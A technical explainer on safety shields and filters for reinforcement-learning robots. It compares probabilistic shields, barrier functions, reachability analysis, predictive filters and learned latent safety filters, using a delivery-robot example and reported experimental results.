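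Suppose the robot is in the left room and the policy proposes the fatal exit. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with any policy that would have been careful in the right room and so meets the limit. If the shield allows it, it must block the fatal exit in the right room, where it interferes with any policy that is careful in the left room. The shield cannot tell these policies apart from the history, because the history doesn't show what the policy would have done in the other room.

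One response is to give the policy the benefit of the doubt. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield adds up the extra risk from each choice so far:

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(q(s_k,d_k)-v(s_k)\bigr)$$

Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$, $v(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s_k$, and $q(s_k,d_k)$ is that lowest probability once $d_k$ is chosen. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays within $\nu-v(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. For the delivery robot, the first crossing adds 0.02 and the second adds $0.98\times0.02=0.0196$. A third would bring the total to about 0.059, so with a 5% limit the shield correctly allows only two crossings.

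However, the optimistic shield fails in the two rooms. The fatal exit adds 0.5 in whichever room the robot enters. This is just within the limit, so the shield allows the exit in both rooms. The shield has strong permissiveness but only a weak form of safety, which requires the choices in any single run to be consistent with some policy that meets the limit.

The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible in every unvisited branch. It has strong safety, but it blocks the fatal exit in both rooms. In the experiments, it was no more permissive than an absolute shield.

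### Building a shield from a log

Heck and colleagues use the term "saturated shields" for shields between these extremes. A saturated shield has strong safety, and allowing any additional policy would break the limit. In the two rooms, one such shield allows the fatal exit only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof gives no general method for computing one.

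Their practical method approaches a saturated shield step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of past situations and choices. For each entry, it provisionally allows the choice and computes the highest probability of a violation under any policy the shield now allows. The choice stays allowed only if that probability is within the limit. The shield is therefore safe at every stage, but the order of the entries matters, because allowing early choices can leave too little risk for later ones.

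This suits a finished policy well because its logs contain the choices it makes, so the shield can allocate the available risk to them. Without a log, an online version first blocks an unfamiliar choice, tests it after the episode ends, and allows it from the next episode if it passes. If the shield updated itself during an episode, it would approve the left fatal exit whenever the robot entered the left room and the right one whenever it entered the right room, and the robot would never survive.

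The guarantee covers one episode. If an episode is a single delivery, a 5% limit still allows the robot to cross every time, and the chance of a fall over 50 deliveries is again 64%. To prevent this, the engineer has to model all 50 deliveries as one episode.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks. The table gives results for an agent that pursued reward without regard to safety, with a risk limit of 20%. Each cell shows the chance of reaching a bad state, then the share of the agent's choices the shield allowed. The step-by-step shield limits the added risk of each choice separately.

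| Task | No shield | Absolute shield | Step-by-step shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 states | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% |
| Drone delivery, 87,000 states | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% |

In two of the four tasks, the step-by-step shield never intervened and the agent exceeded the limit. In the largest task, it allowed more choices at a lower risk than the online shield, but it did not guarantee that result beforehand.

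The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions a second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the absolute shield. It also used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, while the absolute shield used about 10. In most cases, shields built from logs came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data. The extra time, memory and data needed are modest, but the method requires a complete model with correct probabilities, and the largest model here is far smaller than those that absolute shields can handle.

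### What the threshold changes in practice

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates thresholds with a drone that delivers a package among buildings. Each grid cell has its own wind direction, and on each move the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The researchers trained agents without a shield and with shields that looked 20 steps ahead, using thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

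The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where a crash was fairly likely. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of 0, the agent flew all the way round the buildings and ended with a lower reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Surprisingly, the agents that could take some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one that could take none.

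Unlike these agents, the delivery robot has a finished policy that cannot adjust its route to the shield. The shield closes the corridor if the threshold is below 2% and leaves it open otherwise. Cutting the threshold from 5% to 3% therefore changes nothing, but cutting it to 1% leaves the robot going back and forth between S and A.

Changing the threshold is easy because the shield stores the score of every action and only has to compare the scores with the new number. Jansen and colleagues note that this can be done during operation without any new computation. If the threshold dropped to 1% while a robot was at B, no action would pass and the fallback would have to take over. For a shield built from a log, raising the limit is safe because everything the shield allows is still within the limit, but lowering it requires rechecking which of the allowed choices still fit.

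No algorithm can choose the threshold, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* leaves it to the user. An engineer can work out that a crossing has a 2% chance of a fall, but whoever is responsible for the robot and for the people on the stairs must decide how many falls are acceptable. They also need to know what period the threshold covers, because 5% per 50 deliveries is a much stricter limit than 5% per delivery.

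Jansen and colleagues also suggest loosening the shield automatically when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. If the delivery robot's threshold worked this way, the robot would get stuck at S and A, the threshold would rise to 2%, and the robot would cross B, then do the same on the next delivery. An operator who automates the threshold therefore needs to set a ceiling that the procedure cannot raise.

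## Safety filters for continuous motion

The backward computation behind a formal shield needs a finite list of states, but the position and speed of a vehicle or robot arm can take any value. An engineer can divide each variable into steps, but the list quickly becomes very long. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models a small car on a race track with five variables, which are two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The grid has 122, 82, 72, 13 and 17 steps, or about 159 million states. A more realistic car with seven variables, at 50 steps for each of the extra two, would need about 400 billion.

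The actions are also continuous, so an action mask, which marks individual actions in a list, cannot be applied to a policy that outputs a steering angle. Control engineers instead compute a limit on the action from the current state and move the policy's proposed action to the nearest one within that limit. They compute the limit in three main ways.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ is non-negative where the system is safe. The filter allows an action $u$ in state $x$ only if

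$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$; often $\alpha(h)$ is a constant times $h$. Far from danger, $h$ is large and can fall quickly. At the boundary, $h$ is zero and cannot fall, so the system cannot cross it.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving straight towards the edge of the stairwell, $d$ metres away, and the policy commands its speed $u$ in metres per second. The robot must stay half a metre from the edge, so $h=d-0.5$. Driving forward shrinks $d$ at rate $u$, so $\dot h=-u$. With a rate constant of 1, the condition becomes

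$$u\le d-0.5$$

At $d=1.5$ the limit is 1.0, so the filter reduces a requested speed of 1.8 to 1.0. If the policy continually outputs 1.8, the robot slows as it approaches and is still 0.37 metres from the boundary after one second and 0.05 metres from it after three. At any distance above 2.3 metres, the filter would leave the requested speed unchanged. With a rate constant of 2, the robot could stay at 1.8 until $d=1.4$ and would then brake harder.

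With several action variables, the filter finds the nearest safe action by solving a small optimization problem:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

The function $f$ describes how the state changes on its own, and $g$ describes the effect of the action. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. If the robot's proposed speed is 1.8 forwards and 0.4 sideways (parallel to the edge), the program reduces the forward speed to 1.0 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.4.

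### Adding a keep-out zone

A new hazard adds one constraint to the program. Suppose someone reports a spill 1.2 metres ahead of the robot, and the robot must stay half a metre from that as well. The engineer defines $h_2=d_2-0.5$, where $d_2$ is the distance to the spill, and the filter now solves

$$\min_u\ (u-1.8)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\le 1.0,\quad u\le 0.7$$

The robot drives at 0.7. The policy and the first constraint stay as they were.

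As with a formal shield, the guarantee depends on an accurate model and a safe starting position. It also requires a proof that every safe state has an available action that satisfies all the constraints together. In this example the proof is easy, since standing still satisfies both. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) lists systems that stay put when the action is zero among the cases where the program always has a solution. A drone in wind or a moving car can keep moving when the action is zero, and two constraints that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together.

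The filter must also update often enough, because the condition above assumes continuous enforcement. If the filter updated only every 1.5 seconds, the robot would keep moving at 1.0 metre per second for the whole interval and reach the edge of the stairs.

Reis and colleagues show that even a valid filter can leave a system stuck on the boundary of the safe set, because the correction cancels the motion that the original controller commands. The delivery robot gets stuck this way if its policy only ever commands it to go straight ahead.

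### Limited actuators

So far we have assumed that the robot can change speed instantly. To follow the limit $u=d-0.5$ exactly, it has to slow down at a rate numerically equal to its speed, which is 1.0 m/s² at 1.0 m/s. Suppose it can brake at only 0.4 m/s². From 1.0 m/s it then needs $1.0^2/(2\times0.4)=1.25$ metres to stop, but the boundary is only 1.0 metre away. It stops 0.25 metres from the stairs, past the boundary, even though the filter approved its speed.

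The fix is to subtract the stopping distance from the margin. With $v$ for the current speed,

$$h=d-0.5-\frac{v^2}{2\times0.4}$$

At $d=1.5$, this allows at most 0.89 m/s. The formula is easy to find for a robot moving in a straight line, but for most machines nobody knows a general method for finding one.

Safety filters that use standard barrier functions have failed in tests. Wang and colleagues added a filter to a controller racing the five-variable car. With one standard type of barrier function, which ignored the car's limits on acceleration, speed and turn rate, the car crashed in 32 of 100 runs. In *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026), a ground robot with an ordinary barrier function broke its safety rule eight times because the quadratic program had no solution. Methods that looked ahead kept the robot safe in every trial.

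### Reachability value functions

Reachability analysis computes the right margin instead of asking an engineer to guess it. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the nearest violation, negative once the system is in violation. The value function gives the smallest distance the system will ever reach if it behaves as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(x)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau\ge0}\ l(x(\tau))$$

For the delivery robot, the safest behaviour is to brake fully, so $V$ equals the corrected margin above. At $d=1.5$, $V$ is $-0.25$ for a speed of 1.0 and $+0.2$ for a speed of 0.8. The states where $V\ge0$ form the largest possible safe region.

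In discrete time, with $F(x,u)$ as the next state, the value function satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\bigl\{\,l(x),\ \max_u V(F(x,u))\,\bigr\}$$

This computation works backward like a formal shield's, but it produces a distance instead of a yes or no. It also scales poorly with the number of state variables, because computers normally solve it on a grid. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. For their seven-variable racing car, they solved a four-variable simplification and used the result as a barrier function, while a separate controller made the full model follow the simplified one. The car finished 98% of its runs without a collision, and 100% after they added a small buffer. Neural networks can approximate the value function for larger systems, even from camera images, but the original proof does not apply to the approximation.

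The simplest filter of this kind doesn't change the policy's actions until $V$ reaches zero, then applies the safest action at full strength. It intervenes as late as possible, but it can make the machine jerk back and forth at the boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a variant that lets the margin shrink gradually, as a barrier function does.

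A new keep-out zone changes $l$, so the computer has to solve for $V$ again. It isn't safe to compute a value function for the new zone alone and take the smaller of the old and new values. A car might be able to avoid one obstacle only by swerving left and another only by swerving right. Both values would then be positive, but the car would still crash. Fast hardware can make the full computation practical for small models. Wang and colleagues cite a programmable chip that re-solved a four-variable problem four times a second.

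### Predictive filters and backup plans

A predictive filter does not compute the safe region at all. Before each action, it looks for a plan that starts with that action and ends somewhere known to be safe. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the problem as

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\quad&\|u_0-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad&x_{i+1}=F(x_i,u_i),\quad c(x_i,u_i)\le0,\quad x_T\in S_f\end{aligned}$$

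The constraints $c$ contain the safety rules, $T$ is the number of steps the plan covers, and $S_f$ is a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the system safe forever. For the delivery robot, $S_f$ could be standing still outside every keep-out zone. The filter carries out only the first action and then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one to $S_f$.

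Some filters save time by simulating a fixed backup manoeuvre. For example, the robot with weak brakes at $d=1.5$, travelling at 0.8 m/s, needs 0.8 metres to stop, and its filter checks every 0.1 seconds. If the policy keeps commanding that speed, the first interval leaves 0.92 metres before the boundary and the second leaves 0.84, so the filter accepts both. A third would leave only 0.76, so the filter rejects it and brakes, and the robot stops with 0.04 metres to spare.

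A safety filter that looks ahead should also check that the predicted motion ends in a state from which the system can stay safe. The filter in *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) simulated candidate steering commands a short way into the future but did not prove that each one would keep the vehicle safe after that. The filter intervened often when the vehicle started from extreme positions, and the vehicle still left its corridor in some runs.

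A poor backup plan can also make the filter far too cautious. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a hallway with an obstacle that filled the whole width and moved twice as fast as the robot could. The backup plan was to retreat into a side pocket. One filter, model predictive shielding, checked whether the robot could follow its policy for 0.1 seconds and then retreat. It let the policy act unchanged 55% of the time, and the robot never reached its goal. Another, gatekeeper, searched the next ten seconds for any moment when the robot could safely switch to the backup plan. It let the policy act unchanged 88% of the time, and the robot got through the hallway. These are averages over only five trials, but gatekeeper clearly did better because the safest way to reach a pocket is sometimes to move forward first.

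### How the three compare

| | Barrier function | Reachability value function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before use | Finding and proving a valid function | Solving a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables | Finding a backup controller and a safe end state |
| Work per action | A small quadratic program | Evaluating a stored function | Simulating or optimizing a plan |
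| Caution | Depends on the function; can be too strict or too lax | Least, if the model is accurate | Depends on the backup plan and how far ahead it looks |
| Model of the motion | Required | Required | Required |
| New keep-out zone | One more constraint and a new proof | Solve again | One more constraint on the plan |

Wang and colleagues consider predictive filters better suited than barrier functions to rules that change during operation. A predictive filter checks its plans against a newly forbidden zone immediately, whereas a barrier function first needs a new proof. The engineer still has to check that the filter's safe end states lie outside the zone. The safety guarantee also lapses when the zone is added, because the plan the robot was relying on may run through it. The guarantee resumes only once the filter has found a plan that avoids the zone.

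Recent measurements suggest that planning at every step, once the slow option, is now fast enough to be practical. In the hallway test, gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per decision, or 1.3 when it checked the possible switching times in parallel. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a learned controller with a filter took 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 35 for a conventional controller that optimized every move. The unfiltered policies broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes and the filtered ones in none, under the conditions assumed in the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that, for a drifting car, a learned planner with a filter ran 3.6 times faster on average than a conventional predictive planner.

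### SAFTER

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) combines a barrier function with a backup plan on a four-legged robot. The filter simulates slowing to a halt and checks 120 laser distance readings at 20 future moments, which gives 2,400 conditions. A quadratic program that treated each condition as a separate constraint took 30.5 milliseconds per decision. SAFTER instead merges the conditions into a single number that is never larger than the smallest margin, which can only make the filter more cautious. With only one constraint left, a formula gives the nearest safe action, and the whole decision takes 2.5 milliseconds.

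On maps like those used in training, the robot reached its goal in 99.7% of simulated runs with the filter and 95.1% without it. On three unfamiliar maps, it succeeded in 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4% of simulated runs with the filter. Nearly all the remaining simulated runs ended in a collision or a fall. The physical robot succeeded in 73% and 77% of its trials on two real layouts, with 30 trials on each. The proof covers a simplified, continuous model of the motion, while the real system chose a new command ten times a second and checked its backup plan only at sampled moments.

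These policies also trained with the filter in place, and much of the success came from that training. When Cinun and Hu used the same filter but gave the policy a cruder training signal about how the filter changed its actions, the success rate on the hardest map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

### Proving that a safe action always exists

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) address the quadratic program's worst failure, a state where no action satisfies every rule. They write the rules in a logic that handles real numbers. Before deployment, a program tries to prove that the rules allow at least one action for every possible combination of sensor reading and memory of past actions. If the proof fails, the engineer has to change the rules.

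The main example is a robot that navigates by laser readings without a map. One set of rules prevents collisions. Another stops the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place, so that it does not oscillate in front of an obstacle. Each remembered action removes an option, and the robot may eventually have none left. With one memory setting, the shield found a safe action throughout 500 test episodes, but the proof attempt showed that it could still run out of safe actions.

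These experiments are closer than SAFTER's to the case of a hazard discovered after training, because the policies were trained without a shield. Two fully trained policies collided in 3% of runs. With the collision rules added, they stopped colliding and reached the goal in 87% of runs, about as often as before. A policy without access to its laser readings collided in 78% of runs. The collision rules prevented these collisions, but the policy reached the goal in only 40% of runs and in most of the others moved indecisively until time ran out. Adding the rule against repetition and choosing the safe action nearest to the policy's proposal raised success to 69%, with collisions in about 1% of runs because the lasers did not cover every direction.

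In a second test, four simulated agents had to cross a space while keeping their distance from one another, a rule that was not part of their training. They broke the rule in 35–49% of runs without the shield and in none with it. Their success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97% with the shield.

The proof can be stricter than necessary, since it requires a safe action to exist even in states the shielded robot could never reach. The method also does not guarantee a response in real time. If the search for the nearest safe action takes too long, the shield uses any safe action the solver can find, but the solver has no fixed time limit.

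## Learned safety filters

The filters for continuous motion start from a formula for danger, such as the distance to the edge of the stairwell. Some hazards have no such formula. Suppose the delivery robot carries an open bag of sweets and must not spill them. Whether they spill depends on how the bag folds, how the sweets shift inside it and how sharply the robot turns, and nobody knows how to express all that in a formula. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the floor, and a learned safety filter can be trained on labels of this kind instead.

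### Interventions and safety critics

In one older approach, a person watches the robot and takes over when it seems about to do damage, and a classifier learns to recognise the situations that led to a takeover. The training labels therefore mark when the person became worried, which may be well before or after the last moment when the robot could have recovered. Some of these methods also need the person to demonstrate how to recover, according to *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025).

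Another approach trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of each action. In a method called SQRL, the critic $Q$ learns to match the target

$$c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $c$ is 1 if the rule has just been broken and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. If $\gamma$ were 1, $Q$ would be the probability of ever breaking the rule. The filter blocks any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

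Nakamura and colleagues compared SQRL with their own method, the latent safety filter, in a simulation where a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
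|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold prevented a few more accidents but stopped the arm from finishing most of its runs. Both methods used the same model of the world and the same failure labels, so the difference comes from how they turn those labels into a measure of danger.

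### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter has three learned parts. The first is a world model, which contains an encoder and a dynamics model. The encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state, $z$. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state, $z'=f(z,a)$, after an action $a$. The second part is a classifier $\ell(z)$, which is negative where a failure is visible and positive elsewhere. The third is a value function, which estimates whether a failure is still avoidable. It solves the safety Bellman equation:

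$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\bigr\}$$

With $\gamma=1$, this is the reachability equation for known dynamics, applied to predicted latent states. A latent state has hundreds of numbers or more, too many to solve the equation on a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates the solution. This training takes place entirely within the world model's predictions, so it causes no further spills.

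Suppose the classifier gives $+1$ while the sweets are in the bag and $-1$ once they are on the floor. The robot has just turned too sharply, and the bag will tip over on the next step whatever the robot does. The classifier still gives $+1$ because nothing has spilled yet. But with $\gamma=0.9$, the value is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-1)=-0.8$, so the filter detects the danger before the spill.

The discount makes training stable, but it also limits how far ahead the filter can detect danger. If a spill is unavoidable but $n$ steps away, the value in this example is $1-2\times0.9^n$, which becomes positive at seven steps. A filter that makes 15 decisions a second would detect the spill less than half a second ahead. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the value stays negative for more than 6,000 steps.

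Training also produces a fallback policy, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, which picks the action that leads to the highest value. If the original policy proposes $a$, the filter carries out

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } V(f(z,a))>\epsilon\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is slightly above zero to allow for errors. In one toppling run, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

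Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. The policy had learned from people who lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so nothing could spill during its training. Similarly, the delivery robot's policy learned its route while a cover closed the stairwell.

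With the bag open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In 3 of those 4 runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a more careful policy, which spilled a single sweet in 15 runs with or without it. A learned filter can therefore make a finished policy much safer without retraining, although 4 failures in 15 runs is far from the guarantee of a formal shield.

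This filter switches to its fallback abruptly, like the simplest reachability filter. Turning the value function into a barrier function would smooth the switch, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that a value function trained on a classifier's output tends to change too sharply to work as one.

The Skittles filter covers only spills, and adding a second hazard would require retraining the filter, though not the policy. An engineer would have to label new examples, train a new classifier and compute a new value function.

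### AnySafe: a constraint supplied as an image

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a single filter that accepts a new constraint while the robot is in use. The user supplies an image of the unwanted outcome, such as objects in a part of the table that should stay clear. An encoder turns the image into a latent state $z_c$, and the filter keeps the robot away from states that resemble $z_c$.

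This requires a measure of resemblance. The world model's own latent states work badly, because they also record details that have nothing to do with the hazard. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network, the failure projector $g$, on pairs of images labelled with how close together the car or the objects are. The margin is then the negative of the cosine similarity between the two projected states, and the failure set contains every state whose margin is at most $\delta$:

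$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\mathrm{sim}\bigl(g(z),g(z_c)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal F=\{z:\ell(z;z_c)\le\delta\}$$

During training, the program repeatedly picks a random image from the world model's data and treats it as the constraint. The value function $V(z;z_c)$ and the fallback policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}(z;z_c)$ take the constraint as an input, so they learn to handle many constraints. At runtime, the filter allows an action if $V(f(z,a);z_c)>\delta$ and otherwise switches to the fallback policy.

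A statistical method called conformal calibration sets the threshold $\delta$, which determines the size of the forbidden region. The user collects pairs of images that show what they consider the same failure. The program computes $-\mathrm{sim}$ for each of the $N$ pairs and sets $\delta$ to the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest result, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate.

With 99 pairs and $\alpha=0.1$, that is the 90th smallest. If the similarity of that pair is 0.7, then $\delta=-0.7$, and any state with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the constraint image counts as a failure. A new pair from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the threshold. In general,

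$$\Pr\bigl(\ell(z;z_c)\le\delta \mid \text{same failure}\bigr)\ge1-\alpha$$

The user can change the size of the forbidden region without retraining. Subtracting $\delta$ from the margin everywhere also subtracts $\delta$ from the exact value function, so the filter only has to compare the old values with a new threshold.

#### The simulated car

The first test used a simulated car that moved at a constant 1 metre per second and could only steer. The world model learned from 4,000 random drives with no failure labels. The forbidden region was a circle of radius 0.5 metres around the position shown in the constraint image, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.005. They tested AnySafe with 50 constraint images and the single-constraint filters with one circle in the middle of the area. The last column shows how often the fallback policy kept the car safe from 250 starting states where it was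 possible to do so.

| Filter | Unsafe states passed as safe | Safe states blocked | Fallback kept the car safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, true positions | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
| Any constraint, true positions | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| One constraint, camera images | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AnySafe performs about as well as a filter trained for one constraint. Its fallback policy does, but AnySafe passed twice as many unsafe states as the single-constraint filter.

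Calibration controlled the size of the region. With examples labelled for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. The car still entered the forbidden circle in 8% to 12% of runs.

#### The robot arm

In the second test, a real arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards different forbidden regions and replayed them through the filter. For comparison, they trained three ordinary latent filters for three fixed regions and used whichever matched the constraint image best. AnySafe succeeded more often than these filters, and the chocolates came within the threshold distance of the forbidden region less than 2% of the time.

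When the constraint image showed one of the three fixed regions, AnySafe's safety values were similar to those of the filter trained for that region. When the image showed a place between two of these regions, AnySafe detected the hazard, but none of the three fixed filters did. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 made AnySafe intervene earlier and keep a wider margin.

### What the calibration does not cover

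The conformal guarantee applies to the similarity measure, so the filter will usually detect the forbidden outcome when it appears in its input. To block an action in time, the filter must also detect the states from which that outcome is unavoidable. This depends on the value function and the world model, which have no guarantee.

In the car experiment, with $\alpha=0.005$, the similarity measure should recognise at least 99.5% of failures, but the complete filter passed 8.2% of unsafe states. Agrawal and colleagues assume that errors in the value function are small. Calibrating the value function directly would require knowing which states are truly unsafe, and people generally use a learned filter because they do not know this.

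The hazard must also resemble something in the world model's training data. The Skittles filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The encoder probably represented them as bags of sweets, but the dynamics model had learned how a different kind of bag moves.

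For the delivery robot, the user could mark X as a position to avoid by supplying an image of the robot standing there, taken while the cover was still in place. But in all the training data, a robot at B went on to G. The world model would predict the same again, so the filter would allow the move from A to B unless the user made the forbidden region large enough to include B.

A further restriction is that Agrawal and colleagues trained their projector to compare positions, so it would be little use against a hazard such as a torn bag, which can be anywhere. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) instead specify constraints in words and report partial transfer to constraints absent from the training data.

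### Misses and false blocks

Calibrating a filter to miss fewer hazards may make it block many harmless actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this trade-off in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball in a maze. A block somewhere in the maze was visible only to the camera. Each filter checked the planned pushes and applied a brake if it judged them unsafe. They calibrated three filters to miss 2% of hazards. All three used the safety labels, but at different points in training.

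| What the safety labels trained | Safe actions blocked | All hazards missed | Hazards due to the block missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier added to a finished world model | 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model itself | 32% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 16% | 2.1% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of all runs and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, the collision rates fell to 6% and 1%.

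The first filter met its 2% target even though it could not detect the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder got both right in 86% of pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had discarded it. If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same latent state, no classifier can tell them apart from that state, so a filter that must catch the dangerous one has to reject the push in both.

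The 2% limit is an average over all hazards, and most hazards in the maze came from the walls. A filter can therefore stay within the limit while missing a new, less common hazard far more often, which is a serious weakness when the hazard is discovered late.

In other cases the camera cannot show the danger at all. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it always succeeded. It also succeeded in all 20 trials with only the ordinary camera if the world model had been trained to predict thermal images, although it lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

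In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues then calibrated the filter to miss about 12% of spills. The arm spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the target, but the filter also blocked 82% of harmless pours with an empty one. A filter with a touch sensor had the same spill rate and blocked only 40% of the harmless pours. Calibration made the camera-only filter stricter with every bottle because the camera could not show which ones were full.

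### Filters that respond to uncertainty

A filter can also treat the unfamiliar as dangerous. UNISafe, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) present in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where there was plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere. If $u$ measures their disagreement and $\epsilon_u$ is the most the filter will accept, the margin becomes

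$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon_u-u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative either when a failure is visible or when the prediction is unreliable, and the fallback policy learns to avoid both.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. However, UNISafe overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1%.

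Conformal calibration sets $\epsilon_u$ and bounds how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but it does not bound how many hazards the filter misses.

UNISafe can keep a robot out of places it has never been, but it is less useful when a familiar place becomes dangerous. The delivery robot crossed B throughout its training, so the networks would all predict that it goes on to G. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports this kind of failure with a simulated car on a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions were wrong but similar, so the measured disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

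ACoFi, introduced in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), also failed in that test. It compares each safety estimate with an updated one a step later and switches to the fallback sooner if the first proves too optimistic. On the slippery patch, both estimates came from the same faulty value function, so comparing them gave no warning.

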